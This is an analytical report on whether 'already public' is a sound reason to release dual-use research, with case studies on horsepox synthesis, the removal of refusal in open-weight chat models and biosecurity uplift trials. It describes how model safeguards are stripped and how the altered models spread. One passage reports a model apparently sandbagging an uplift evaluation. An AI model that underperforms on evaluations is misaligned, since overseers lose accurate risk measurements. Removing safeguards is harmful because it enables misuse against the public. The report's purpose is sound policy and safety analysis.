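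There is some evidence that the guess is often wrong. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way, and found that full disclosure sped up the attacks. If attackers in general had already known about the flaws, full disclosure should have made little difference.

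Some authors who rely on the premise do not fully act on it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how people can influence which sources AI search engines cite. Its ethics statement defends publication partly by arguing that the threat is "already commercialized", since would-be manipulators can buy the know-how or observe it. But the team withholds its content-generation templates and other tools that would directly make misuse easier. Withholding them would achieve nothing if every would-be manipulator already had such tools, so the team evidently believes, probably correctly, that some do not.

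The premise also covers people who could *easily get* the information. When OpenAI delayed releasing the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show how straightforward this would be for a malicious actor. The students showed that two capable computer scientists could do it, but they did not show that people who wanted to flood the web with fake reviews could.

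Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, researchers can widely share anything that is easy to discover, because those misusers know it already or soon will. If there are many misusers and most are unskilled, they may never make even an easy discovery by themselves. So the premise can be true of a foreign intelligence service but false of almost everyone else.

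### Releasing it again adds nothing they can use

A release might add nothing because its readers already know its contents or because they could not use them. Defenders of the horsepox paper gave both reasons. In CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, David Evans, who led the work, said, "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field." Noyce and Evans wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that the world is full of talented scientists who need no blueprint, and that the work requires advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall agreed in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such experiments would remain technically challenging after publication, which would limit misuse by some types of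 people.

Inglesby (2018) disputed this in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, arguing that the paper lowered the technical hurdles because it described how its authors had dealt with the difficulties they met. He quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who sat on the World Health Organization's smallpox research committee: "There are things in this paper that I wouldn't know how to do". Inglesby acknowledged that some virologists saw no major technical advance, but still thought it unwise to put the full details in one manuscript.

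Even if the defenders are right that experts do not need the paper and amateurs cannot use it, some people are in between. Shevlane and Dafoe place them in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. A release does the most harm when many people who want to misuse it are in that zone.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter:

$$\text{marginal harm} = N \times (a_1 - a_0) \times p \times h$$

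$N$ is the number of people interested in the harmful use, $a_1$ is the share of them who could carry it out with the release, and $a_0$ is the share who could do so without it. The chance that an able person causes harm is $p$, and the size of the harm is $h$.

In an example with invented numbers, a method for altering an AI model has been public for a year as a technical paper, and 10,000 people would like to misuse it. Only 1% of them, or 100 people, can turn the paper into something that works. Somebody then releases a packaged version that runs with one command, which 8%, or 800 people, can use. If each person who can use the method has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious incident, the expected number of incidents rises eightfold, from 0.01 to 0.08, although nobody has published a new fact.

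Suppose instead that only 100 people are interested, all of them experts, and that 90% of them could already use the method. The package raises this to 95%. With the same chance of an incident, it adds 0.0005 expected incidents, 1/140 as many as in the first case. An author who assumes the second case when the first is the real one will badly underestimate the harm.

The decision remains imprecise even with the formula. Researchers can measure how much a release changes the share of people who succeed at a task by giving one group the release and another only what was public before. The number of interested people and the chance that one of them acts are much harder to estimate, and either estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A factor of eight matters little if the starting risk is negligible and a great deal if each incident could kill thousands.

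### Drawing attention to known facts

The formula also assumes that the number of interested people stays the same, but a release can change that too. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, catalogued the ways true information can lead to harm. He distinguished six ways of passing on information, three of which matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a prepared person can develop alone, and sometimes just from proof that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a powerful idea or fact, even one that is already "known" and published.

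In Bostrom's account of the attention hazard, someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to do it and must find out which are worth trying. Experts who publicly concentrate on the most dangerous ones do part of that work for them. He concluded that discussing an idea can do further harm even after it is in the public domain.

In the invented example, suppose there is no package, but news coverage of the original paper triples the number of interested people to 30,000. The share who can use the paper stays at 1%, so the number who can use it rises from 100 to 300, and expected incidents rise from 0.01 to 0.03.

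Something similar may have happened with horsepox. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, pointed out that anyone familiar with synthetic biology already knew large poxviruses could be built, because laboratories had assembled much larger genomes. Most people would never have made the connection, but news articles about the horsepox paper explained it. Lewis and colleagues give a darker example, in which al-Qaeda started its own biological weapons programme because Americans were worried about bioterrorism.

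Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, left out citations where he mentioned that dangerous material was online, and told his readers the omission was deliberate. He thought that each link to an already public hazard contributed to a "tragedy of the commons" in which dangerous details become easy for everyone to find, though he accepted that a single link may seem nearly harmless.

Almost any discussion of a risk could create an attention hazard, including a discussion meant to reduce that risk. Bostrom listed possible harms and did not try to estimate how common or serious they are. Secrecy can also attract attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the government tried to ban it. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

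The hazard is probably greatest when the fact is obscure and the list of possible attacks is long. When thousands of people already discuss a technique on public forums, another paper about it draws little additional attention. The "already public" argument is stronger in that case because the information is well known, not merely available.

### Only added harm counts

Without this premise, it would be hard to publish anything technical. A chemistry textbook contains facts that have helped poisoners, but reprinting it does not make the publisher responsible for every poisoning. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions proportionate to the danger. A researcher who withholds a result gives up its benefits, which would be perverse if the harms will happen anyway.

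The premise becomes less convincing when authors extend it from what others have published to what others are expected to publish. They argue that releasing a result today adds nothing if a rival group will release the same result next month. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) records a disagreement about this. Some people think restricting research is futile when the incentives to develop a technology are strong or the barriers are low, while others think a delay can still make a significant difference, especially if it gives people time to build defences. The invented example illustrates the second view. If the 1 in 10,000 chance is for each year, releasing the package a year ahead of a rival adds 0.07 expected incidents, which the rival's later release does not undo.

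Shevlane and Dafoe go further and would have researchers deciding whether to publish ignore claims that another group will soon publish or that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Ten groups could publish a whole dangerous method between them while each truthfully said that its own tenth added little.

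This argument is more persuasive about future publications than past ones. A field can still decide not to publish something, but once the complete method is on thousands of computers, the field can't take it back, and researchers have to take that into account. It also matters whether the field can coordinate. If one careful group withholds a minor result while everyone else publishes, it gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents almost nothing.

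### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why "someone else will publish it" is so often true and why it is nevertheless a bad reason to publish. Suppose that $N$ groups hold the same unpublished result, and that each of them wants only what is best for everyone. The true value of publishing is $V$, which is negative if publication would do more harm than good. Each group estimates $V$ with a random error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one group stays silent about a harmful result with probability $F(-V)$. The probability that at least one group publishes is therefore

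$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and $V$ is −1, so that publishing would be clearly bad, a single group wrongly publishes about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group publishes rises to about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten. This happens even though no group is selfish or careless, because the most optimistic group's estimate determines whether the work is published.

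A researcher who predicts that somebody will publish may well be right, but the prediction is not evidence that publication is safe. It would hold even if nearly every group thought the release harmful. It can also be self-fulfilling, because if every group reasons that another will publish anyway, they may all publish something each would have preferred to keep private.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Morland's hydrogen bomb article. Only four governments are thought to have known the secret, and each had decided not to share it, but a magazine weighed the harms and benefits differently. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the horsepox work was a similar case. Inglesby noted that many journals may reject a worrying paper, but only one has to accept it for it to be published.

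To correct for the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone. Groups can discuss the decision, accept a majority vote, or each demand a larger expected benefit before publishing. In one version of their model, a single group should publish if it estimates the benefit to be above zero. With two groups, each should publish only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A researcher might also treat the silence of others as evidence. If three other laboratories have probably found the same weakness in a model and none has written about it, they may know of a danger that the researcher has missed. They may also be protecting a product or be too busy to write, so their silence is weak evidence unless the researcher can ask them about it.

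The main objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judged by past experience, their principle would not clearly have made the world better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue that people who act alone have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past scholars were probably too deferential for other reasons, so the curse had a useful effect on them, whereas modern science gives prizes for being first.

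That reply seems right for most machine-learning research, where researchers normally publish their results. It would be less convincing inside a company that forbids its staff to discuss safety problems. There, the pressure towards silence may be much stronger than any bias towards disclosure, and an employee who applied the principle of conformity could help to hide something the public ought to know.

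### How one leak can license every later release

The prior-publication test makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Suppose that nine groups correctly withhold a result and a tenth publishes it by mistake. The information is now public, so the other nine can release their own versions and pass the test. The least cautious group has in effect decided for everyone, and the test doesn't require the others to consider whether that decision was right.

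The later versions won't be identical either. The tenth group might have posted a rough description. Another group cites that description and publishes working code, a third cites the code and publishes a trained file, and a fourth builds a tool that runs the file at the click of a button. Each of these later groups can say that the same thing was already public, which is nearly true compared with the version just before. It is far from true when the final tool is compared with the rough description, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that such small additions can add up to a substantial risk.

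An author who expects an ethics board to object could also cheat the test by posting a draft on a personal website, waiting a few weeks, and then pointing out that the material is already available. A board can guard against this by asking who made the earlier release and whether it was justified. If the earlier release was a mistake, the board may still decide that most of the damage is done and allow the new one, but only after considering what the new version adds.

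Caution about public material can go too far, as it does in the American rules on official secrets, which keep leaked documents classified. A researcher who refuses to discuss a technique already in wide use protects nobody and makes it harder for developers to respond.

### New to reviewers, old to the ethics board

Authors who use the argument also have to explain what their paper contributes. Noyce and Evans described horsepox as the largest virus anyone had assembled, and said that assembling it showed that probably no viral pathogen is beyond the reach of synthetic biology. Evans replied to critics that everything the paper described was well known. Greg Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, responded that nobody had synthesised a virus of that family before, so there was now a new route to smallpox.

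Evans may not have contradicted himself, because a team can get a new result by applying familiar methods to a new object. An interpretability team might use a standard tool on a new model and find something interesting about how it stores facts. The finding would be new, but any misuse would depend on the tool, which people already had. The team could then honestly tell reviewers that its work is new and tell an ethics board that the part open to misuse was already public.

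The defence fails when a paper's new contribution is what would help a misuser. Proof that something works can be valuable to a misuser because it removes the risk of spending months on an impossible project, which is what Bostrom meant by an idea hazard. A paper that presents its method mainly as faster, cheaper or more reliable than earlier ones cannot also be defended as adding nothing for people who would misuse it. A board can check for this by asking what a person with bad intentions could do with the contribution stated in the abstract.

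Authors have a strong reason to describe their work differently to different readers. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separated the security motive for disclosure from the competitive motive and noted that they are largely independent. He was writing about software makers and government agencies, but the distinction also fits researchers, who compete for publications and credit that depend on novelty, whatever the effect on security. An ethics board that sees the safety statement but not the submission to reviewers is likely to get the more modest account of the work.

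### If nothing is added, what is gained?

If misusers could already find everything in a release, honest readers probably learn little from it either. In Swire's model, information in the public domain helps both attackers and defenders very little. An author who claims that a release greatly benefits science but gives misusers no new help therefore has to explain the difference.

Publishing material that is already public can sometimes help honest users more than misusers, because honest users need a lawful licence and a version they can cite. Defenders may also be able to do more with the same facts. Shapiro and Siegel observe that Gorman's map, though of interest to terrorists, also implicitly showed cost-effective ways to remove weak points in the network, which only the network's owners could carry out. A paper on how a model's safeguards fail might similarly give the model's developer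 the evidence to justify funding a repair, even if attackers had known about the failure for months.

In other cases the author could release only the part that brings the benefit. Inglesby argued that the Alberta team did not need to publish the synthesis to study horsepox as a vaccine. He also reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have shared its own strain, so the team did not need to make the virus. Esvelt suggested that the researchers could have published how well the vaccine worked without saying where the virus came from. An interpretability team could similarly report how often an attack on a model's internals succeeded and leave out the file that carries it out.

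A defender of openness can fairly answer that if a release adds no harm, even a tiny benefit justifies it. But authors rarely know that the added harm is zero. They can only estimate roughly who is interested, what those people can already do, and how much easier the release would make it. When the benefit is a slightly more convenient copy of something honest researchers already use, a small error in that estimate could mean the release does more harm than good.

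## A test case: the study of how models refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users of an open-weight model can try to undo that training on their own computers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024) reported that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended on one internal feature, which anyone with the weights could switch off. The team also published its code and presented the work at that year's NeurIPS conference.

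The team considered whether publishing the study would help people misuse models, and it published its reasoning. Other researchers have since counted the altered models and looked for misuse, so readers can compare that reasoning with what happened.

### Two versions of the ethics statement

The team first announced the result in April 2024, in a blog post called *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. The researchers gave two reasons for thinking publication was safe. Others had already shown that further training on malicious examples could cheaply undo a chat model's safety training, and the developers of every model in the study had also released a version without safety training. The team concluded, "we don't view disclosure of our methodology as introducing new risk."

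By June the claim was more modest. Arditi and colleagues still wrote that it was widely known that further training could remove the safeguards of open-weight models. But they acknowledged that their method was simpler, since it needed no training and no collection of harmful answers, and that it could alter a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They wrote that it "marginally lowers the bar", but they did not believe it would "substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing open weights.

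The third premise of the prior-publication argument is that a release adds nothing a misuser can use. The April post asserted this, but the June paper dropped the claim and offered only a judgment that the addition was small.

The newer method saved little money. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites an earlier team that stripped most of the protections from a model of the same size for under $200, and a saving of $195 would hardly matter to a fraud ring. The older method, further training, also worked at least as well. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tested samples of altered models on harmful prompts. Models altered by further training answered 78% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 68% for those altered by the newer method. The newer method reduced the skill needed by more, because a person no longer had to assemble training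 data or know how to train a model.

The June statement omits the April post's second reason, which was the weaker of the two. A model without safety training usually has no chat training either. It tends to continue a text instead of answering a question, so a casual user would find it a poor substitute.

Arditi and colleagues also called their method novel in the abstract, while in the ethics statement they called it a small step beyond what people already knew. The horsepox researchers had done much the same, but here both descriptions are in one document, where any reviewer could compare them. Both are fair, since the paper used a new method to get a known result.

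The statement ended with a warning that the risk of misuse, though perhaps relatively low in 2024, could become significant in the near future as models improved. The team treated this as a reason to publish, because policymakers needed to know how fragile the safeguards were. The warning was also a reason for caution, because the method will work on better models too if they refuse in the same way.

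### From 600 altered models to 6,000

The number of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, that had been altered by the new method rose from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. These now outnumber models altered in other ways, according to research by NCITE (2026), a counter-terrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. The centre demonstrated "jailbroken" AI to members of Congress in April 2026.

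The tenfold rise in altered models was faster than the growth of the whole site. Lin and colleagues put the site at about 700,000 models in June 2024, and Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million in 2025, after a year in which the number nearly doubled. Even if the total had reached 3 million by May 2026, it would have grown a little more than fourfold, and about one model in 500 would be altered. The comparison is rough, partly because NPR gives no month for its 2024 figure.

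Some of the growth is probably substitution. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 "uncensored" models in 2025, and traced 1,620 to training on uncensored data and only 548 to the newer method. If the newer method has since overtaken the older ones, many people who would have altered a model anyway may have switched to an easier way. Those people add to the count without adding to the harm. The people who matter for the ethics statement are those who would not have managed to alter a model before, and no count separates them from those who switched.

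The trend also began before the paper. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj, who tracked a similar set, saw the fastest growth in the second half of 2024, just after the paper came out, but noticed that jumps tended to follow the release of popular new open-weight models. NPR attributes the latest surge to software that automates the whole alteration, which once required a senior specialist and now takes a few minutes on a cheap laptop.

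Arditi and colleagues did not release that software, but its developer could have used their argument, since the method had by then been public for well over a year. Going from a research paper to an automatic program makes a much bigger difference to an unskilled user than the drop from $200 to $5 made to a skilled one.

### What the counts measure

Sokhansanj's study covers 8,608 repositories (pages from which people can download a model) that he found by searching Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored". He then tested 20 modified models from these repositories and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Smaller models were sometimes as compliant as much larger ones.

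However, the figures cover every method of modification, so they do not show what this paper contributed. An answer counts as "compliance" even if it is partial, inaccurate or would not help anyone do harm. Even before modification, one of the five models complied with 39% of the requests.

Counts of repositories also overstate how many different models exist. About three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues identified were compressed copies. If the same were true of the 6,000 in NPR's count, there would be roughly 1,500 distinct alterations. A single account hosted 1,593 of the repositories Sokhansanj studied. Compressed copies still matter because they let people run a model on ordinary computers, but a tenth copy expands access much less than the first.

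Download counts are a better measure of use, though still not a good one. Sokhansanj's repositories had about 43 million downloads in total, only slightly more than a single popular unmodified model. One person may download the same model many times, and roughly half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. In the marginal-harm formula, all these figures bear on how many people can use an altered model, not on how many of them will cause harm or how much.

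### Evidence of misuse

Lin and colleagues looked for misuse directly and identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Of these applications, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and, according to earlier reports, provided prompts associated with child sexual abuse. They also found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three underground forums. Some advertised criminal services, and others taught newcomers to build their own.

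Little of this seems to depend on the 2024 finding. The uncensored model that appeared in the most applications, 18 of the 52, dates from 2023. Some sellers on the forums said their services ran on a model that had been on Hugging Face since March 2022.

NPR's examples are more relevant. Several people on X said they had used models altered by the new method to make pornography. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended the automated software. In a chat room for Islamic State supporters, a participant claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI, but NPR did not connect that AI to this method.

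These are anecdotes, but the scam caller is exactly the person the ethics statement left out. The caller still had to ask even though further training had long been public, which puts such a person in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, told NPR that he worries less about the information altered models provide than about their encouragement. Some respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, which might push an isolated person further. If much of the harm comes from encouragement, it matters little whether the facts in the models' answers were already public.

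Little harm from these models has been documented, but that is only weak evidence that little has occurred. People run the models on their own machines, where no company can see what they ask, and criminal cases reach court months or years after the events.

### Would somebody else have found it?

Several groups were close to the same result. Arditi and colleagues credit one of their co-authors, Nina Rimsky, with first proposing the idea in 2023, and two of the co-authors posted early experiments that year. They also cite two other groups that had studied how models represent harmfulness internally, and a third that had weakened a model's safeguards by removing a small part of the model. After the April post, researchers from one of these groups complained that the post had not credited their earlier paper, which they said had a very similar result. Rimsky answered that the new work disabled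 refusal fully and did much less damage to the model's other abilities.

Somebody would therefore probably have published a comparable method within a year or so. If so, the paper is responsible only for whatever harm came from having the method early, not for everything people have done with the 6,000 models. That harm was probably small because the models of 2024 were weak. The unilateralist's curse is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument, and having such a method equally early for a far more capable model could do much more harm.

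The team could also have published the finding and withheld the code. That would have slowed casual users, but probably not for long. Of the 548 altered models that Lin and colleagues traced to this method, 180 came with a reference to the script that produced them, and these references pointed to only six different scripts. A few programmers had evidently done the work for many others, and they could probably have written their scripts from the paper alone.

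### What people gained from the finding

The same finding that made it possible to remove refusal also gave developers a way to strengthen it, as Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Turning the Spell Around*. One Yi model with 6 billion parameters went from refusing 81.3% of harmful requests to 99.5%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. The drop was larger for the smallest model they tested, which stopped answering about 7% of the harmless requests. They also restored refusal in models whose makers had deliberately trained it away.

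This helps a company that wants to run an open-weight model safely, but it doesn't stop someone who has downloaded the weights to misuse them, because that person can leave the improvement out or try to undo it. Abu Shairah and colleagues also cite a training method designed to resist this kind of alteration, which is closer to what the original team hoped to encourage. The finding also gives developers a test to run before they release a model's weights, which is to try to switch off its refusals and see what is left.

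Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) have since corrected the original account in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They examined eleven kinds of refusal in two models, from refusals of hate speech to refusals of incomplete requests, and found that the different kinds correspond to different internal patterns. Strengthening any of these patterns had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, and the choice of pattern mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Refusals were harder to switch off in one of the two models, which Joad and colleagues take as a sign that it has several routes to refusing. A developer could try to build on that redundancy, and researchers would not have looked for it if the first result had stayed private.

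The benefit for policy is harder to find. Arditi and colleagues hoped to inform decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models. NCITE's demonstration in Congress came almost two years later, when thousands of altered models were already online. Afterwards, Representative Andy Ogles described the software as being on "kind of the black market", although NPR pointed out that anyone can download it from ordinary websites. The technical literature had shown since 2023 that safeguards on open weights are easy to remove, but at least one legislator who needed to know this still had not fully understood it.

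### Which premises held

The first premise, that the same information was already public, was true only of the result. Anyone who followed the field knew that safeguards on open-weight models could be removed, but nobody had published such an easy method for removing them, and that method then spread.

The second premise was true for competent engineers and for the people behind commercial services, who were already using uncensored models, but not for people like the would-be scam caller. The third was false by the team's own account in June, and the later growth suggests that the method added more than "marginally" once other people had packaged it. How much harm resulted is unknown.

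Arditi and colleagues were right to accept the fourth premise and ask about added harm, but they asked mostly about the models of 2024. They foresaw that the answer could change, and what they published would still be available if it did.

The decision to publish still looks defensible because the models were weak, rediscovery was likely, and developers could put the finding to use. Those are better reasons than prior publication, but they have to be checked again for each new result. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that open-weight models are now less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the argument that the models are weak is already less convincing than it was.

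## Marginal uplift in biosecurity

Counting altered models could not show how many people had gained a new ability. Biosecurity researchers have the same problem in working out whether AI helps people make biological weapons. Since 2023, some have tried to solve it with experiments in which one group of people gets an AI model, another gets only the resources available without it, and the researchers compare how well the two groups do the same task.

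Marginal uplift is the difference $a_1 - a_0$, where $a_1$ is the share of people who succeed with the model and $a_0$ is the share who succeed without it. It is the middle term of the marginal-harm formula. Researchers often report the ratio $a_1 / a_0$ instead, which can give a very different impression. A rise from 1% to 4% is fourfold but adds three successes per hundred people, while a rise from 50% to 70% is 1.4-fold and adds twenty.

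An author who relies on the prior-publication test in effect claims that $a_1 - a_0$ is zero, usually without having measured it. The claim may be right, but it has no margin of error, and readers cannot tell which people it applies to. Even a measured figure needs explaining. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the label leaves open the study's design, the quantity it estimates, and whether the effect was good or bad.

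### Why the baseline decides the answer

Suppose that 15% of people can complete some task with a new AI model. How much the model adds depends on what the comparison group had, as these invented numbers show:

| What the comparison group had | Share who succeed without the new model | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, no internet | 1% | 14 points | 15 |
| Internet only | 5% | 10 points | 3 |
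| Internet and existing AI models | 12% | 3 points | 1.25 |

All three rows are true of the same model. The top row mostly measures the value of the internet, which almost everyone now uses. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that the useful comparison was with a search engine. A search engine can find the sources a language model learned from, but the model can also combine them and fit its answers to what the user already knows. Sandbrink also described a classroom exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to learn about dangerous pathogens within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it can't show how much the chatbots added.

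Most later studies use the internet-only baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as what a model adds to search engines, open literature and community forums. This baseline is getting harder to create, because search engines now show AI summaries. In the largest laboratory trial, the researchers had to block AI tools on the participants' laptops and the network, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still said they had occasionally used AI.

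A developer deciding whether to release one more model may reasonably prefer the comparison in the bottom row. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a trial, in which the comparison group used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, as well as the internet. The trial had 20 participants, and the median score was zero with either model. With so many scores of zero, a trial that small cannot distinguish a harmless model from one that helps a little.

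With the baseline in the bottom row, as with the prior-publication test, small additions by successive developers can add up unnoticed. Comparing against an internet-only baseline would show the total. If a developer publishes both figures, readers can see how much the release adds to the risk and how much AI as a whole has changed it.

### Trials on paper

In the early trials, participants wrote plans, which experts then graded. In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a study in which small teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. There were 15 teams, according to a summary by Gupta and colleagues. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up about 64% of the time even if the models made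 no difference. The models dated from the summer of 2023.

OpenAI published a larger study the same month, with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Some of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are better read as evidence that the models of 2023 added too little for studies of this size to detect, though many people cited them as evidence that AI added nothing.

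When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model, without its safeguards, scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. The estimate was rough because each group had only about ten people, but Anthropic could not rule out a serious risk and released the model with stricter protections.

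Companies' published uplift results have not risen steadily since. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares them and finds a dip for Claude Opus 4.6. This may be because the model recognised the trial as a test, as Claude sometimes seems to do, and deliberately underperformed. When a model underperforms in an uplift trial, its release looks safer than it is.

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the research company Nemesys Insights, ran one of the largest trials so far. Their 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with 139 working on the biological scenario. Participants had some relevant education but no degree in the subject. One group used an unreleased AI model, another used only a search engine, and a third started with a search engine and revised its plans with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing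 who had used AI.

The team called the uplift "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Experts still rated 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans as reflecting expert-level instruction. A model can therefore give some users excellent explanations without measurably improving the average plan. Amazon added safeguards, retested the model, and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

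This standard guards against false alarms. A model that greatly improved new plans but did little for existing ones would not meet it, even though the model would greatly help someone starting from nothing. A developer that wanted to avoid missing a danger would need a different rule, perhaps one that assumed uplift until the data ruled it out.

AI helps novices much more when they answer questions at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers 57 people with little knowledge of biology. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months. The other 47 could program and did longer computing tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

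### The laboratory trial

Making a weapon takes laboratory work, so good answers to questions may be of little use to someone who cannot do that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct test of this by Active Site, a nonprofit, in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

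Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes are too few to show that AI adds nothing. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

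Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress, and people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimate that AI raises a novice's chance of completing a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than the planned comparison. A modest gain is still the best reading of the trial as a whole.

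Before the wet lab results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that respondents predicted 12% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The forecasters overestimated the uplift and put the baseline at nearly twice its real value. An author who claims in an ethics statement that anyone could already do something is also estimating a baseline, usually with less thought.

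Test scores were also a poor guide to how participants would do. In reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Most participants still failed, even though they had access to o3.

The fourfold gain at a computer and the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory come from very different kinds of study, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates. The difference between them therefore does not show that most of the benefit disappears in the laboratory. The paper recommends measuring separately how far AI helps people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out the physical work and recover from failure, and reporting the results for each kind of user. A state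 programme might gain little in relative terms because it is already capable, but a small gain combined with specialist staff and equipment could matter more than a large gain for a lone amateur.

### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that written instructions do not convey. Sandbrink counts everything that protocols leave out, from details of a particular laboratory's equipment to muscle memory. The standard historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. It employed a virologist with a doctorate who had the relevant protocols, but it still failed. Sandbrink thinks the most likely reason was a lack of tacit knowledge.

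If this is right, even a complete and easily found paper may not enable its reader to do anything. This is the best support for the third premise of the prior-publication argument.

Researchers disagree about how much of this barrier remains. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that laboratory skill comes from working beside a mentor, not from text, and that AI risk assessments tend to overlook it. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already eroded parts of the barrier. Video is an obvious example, and both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

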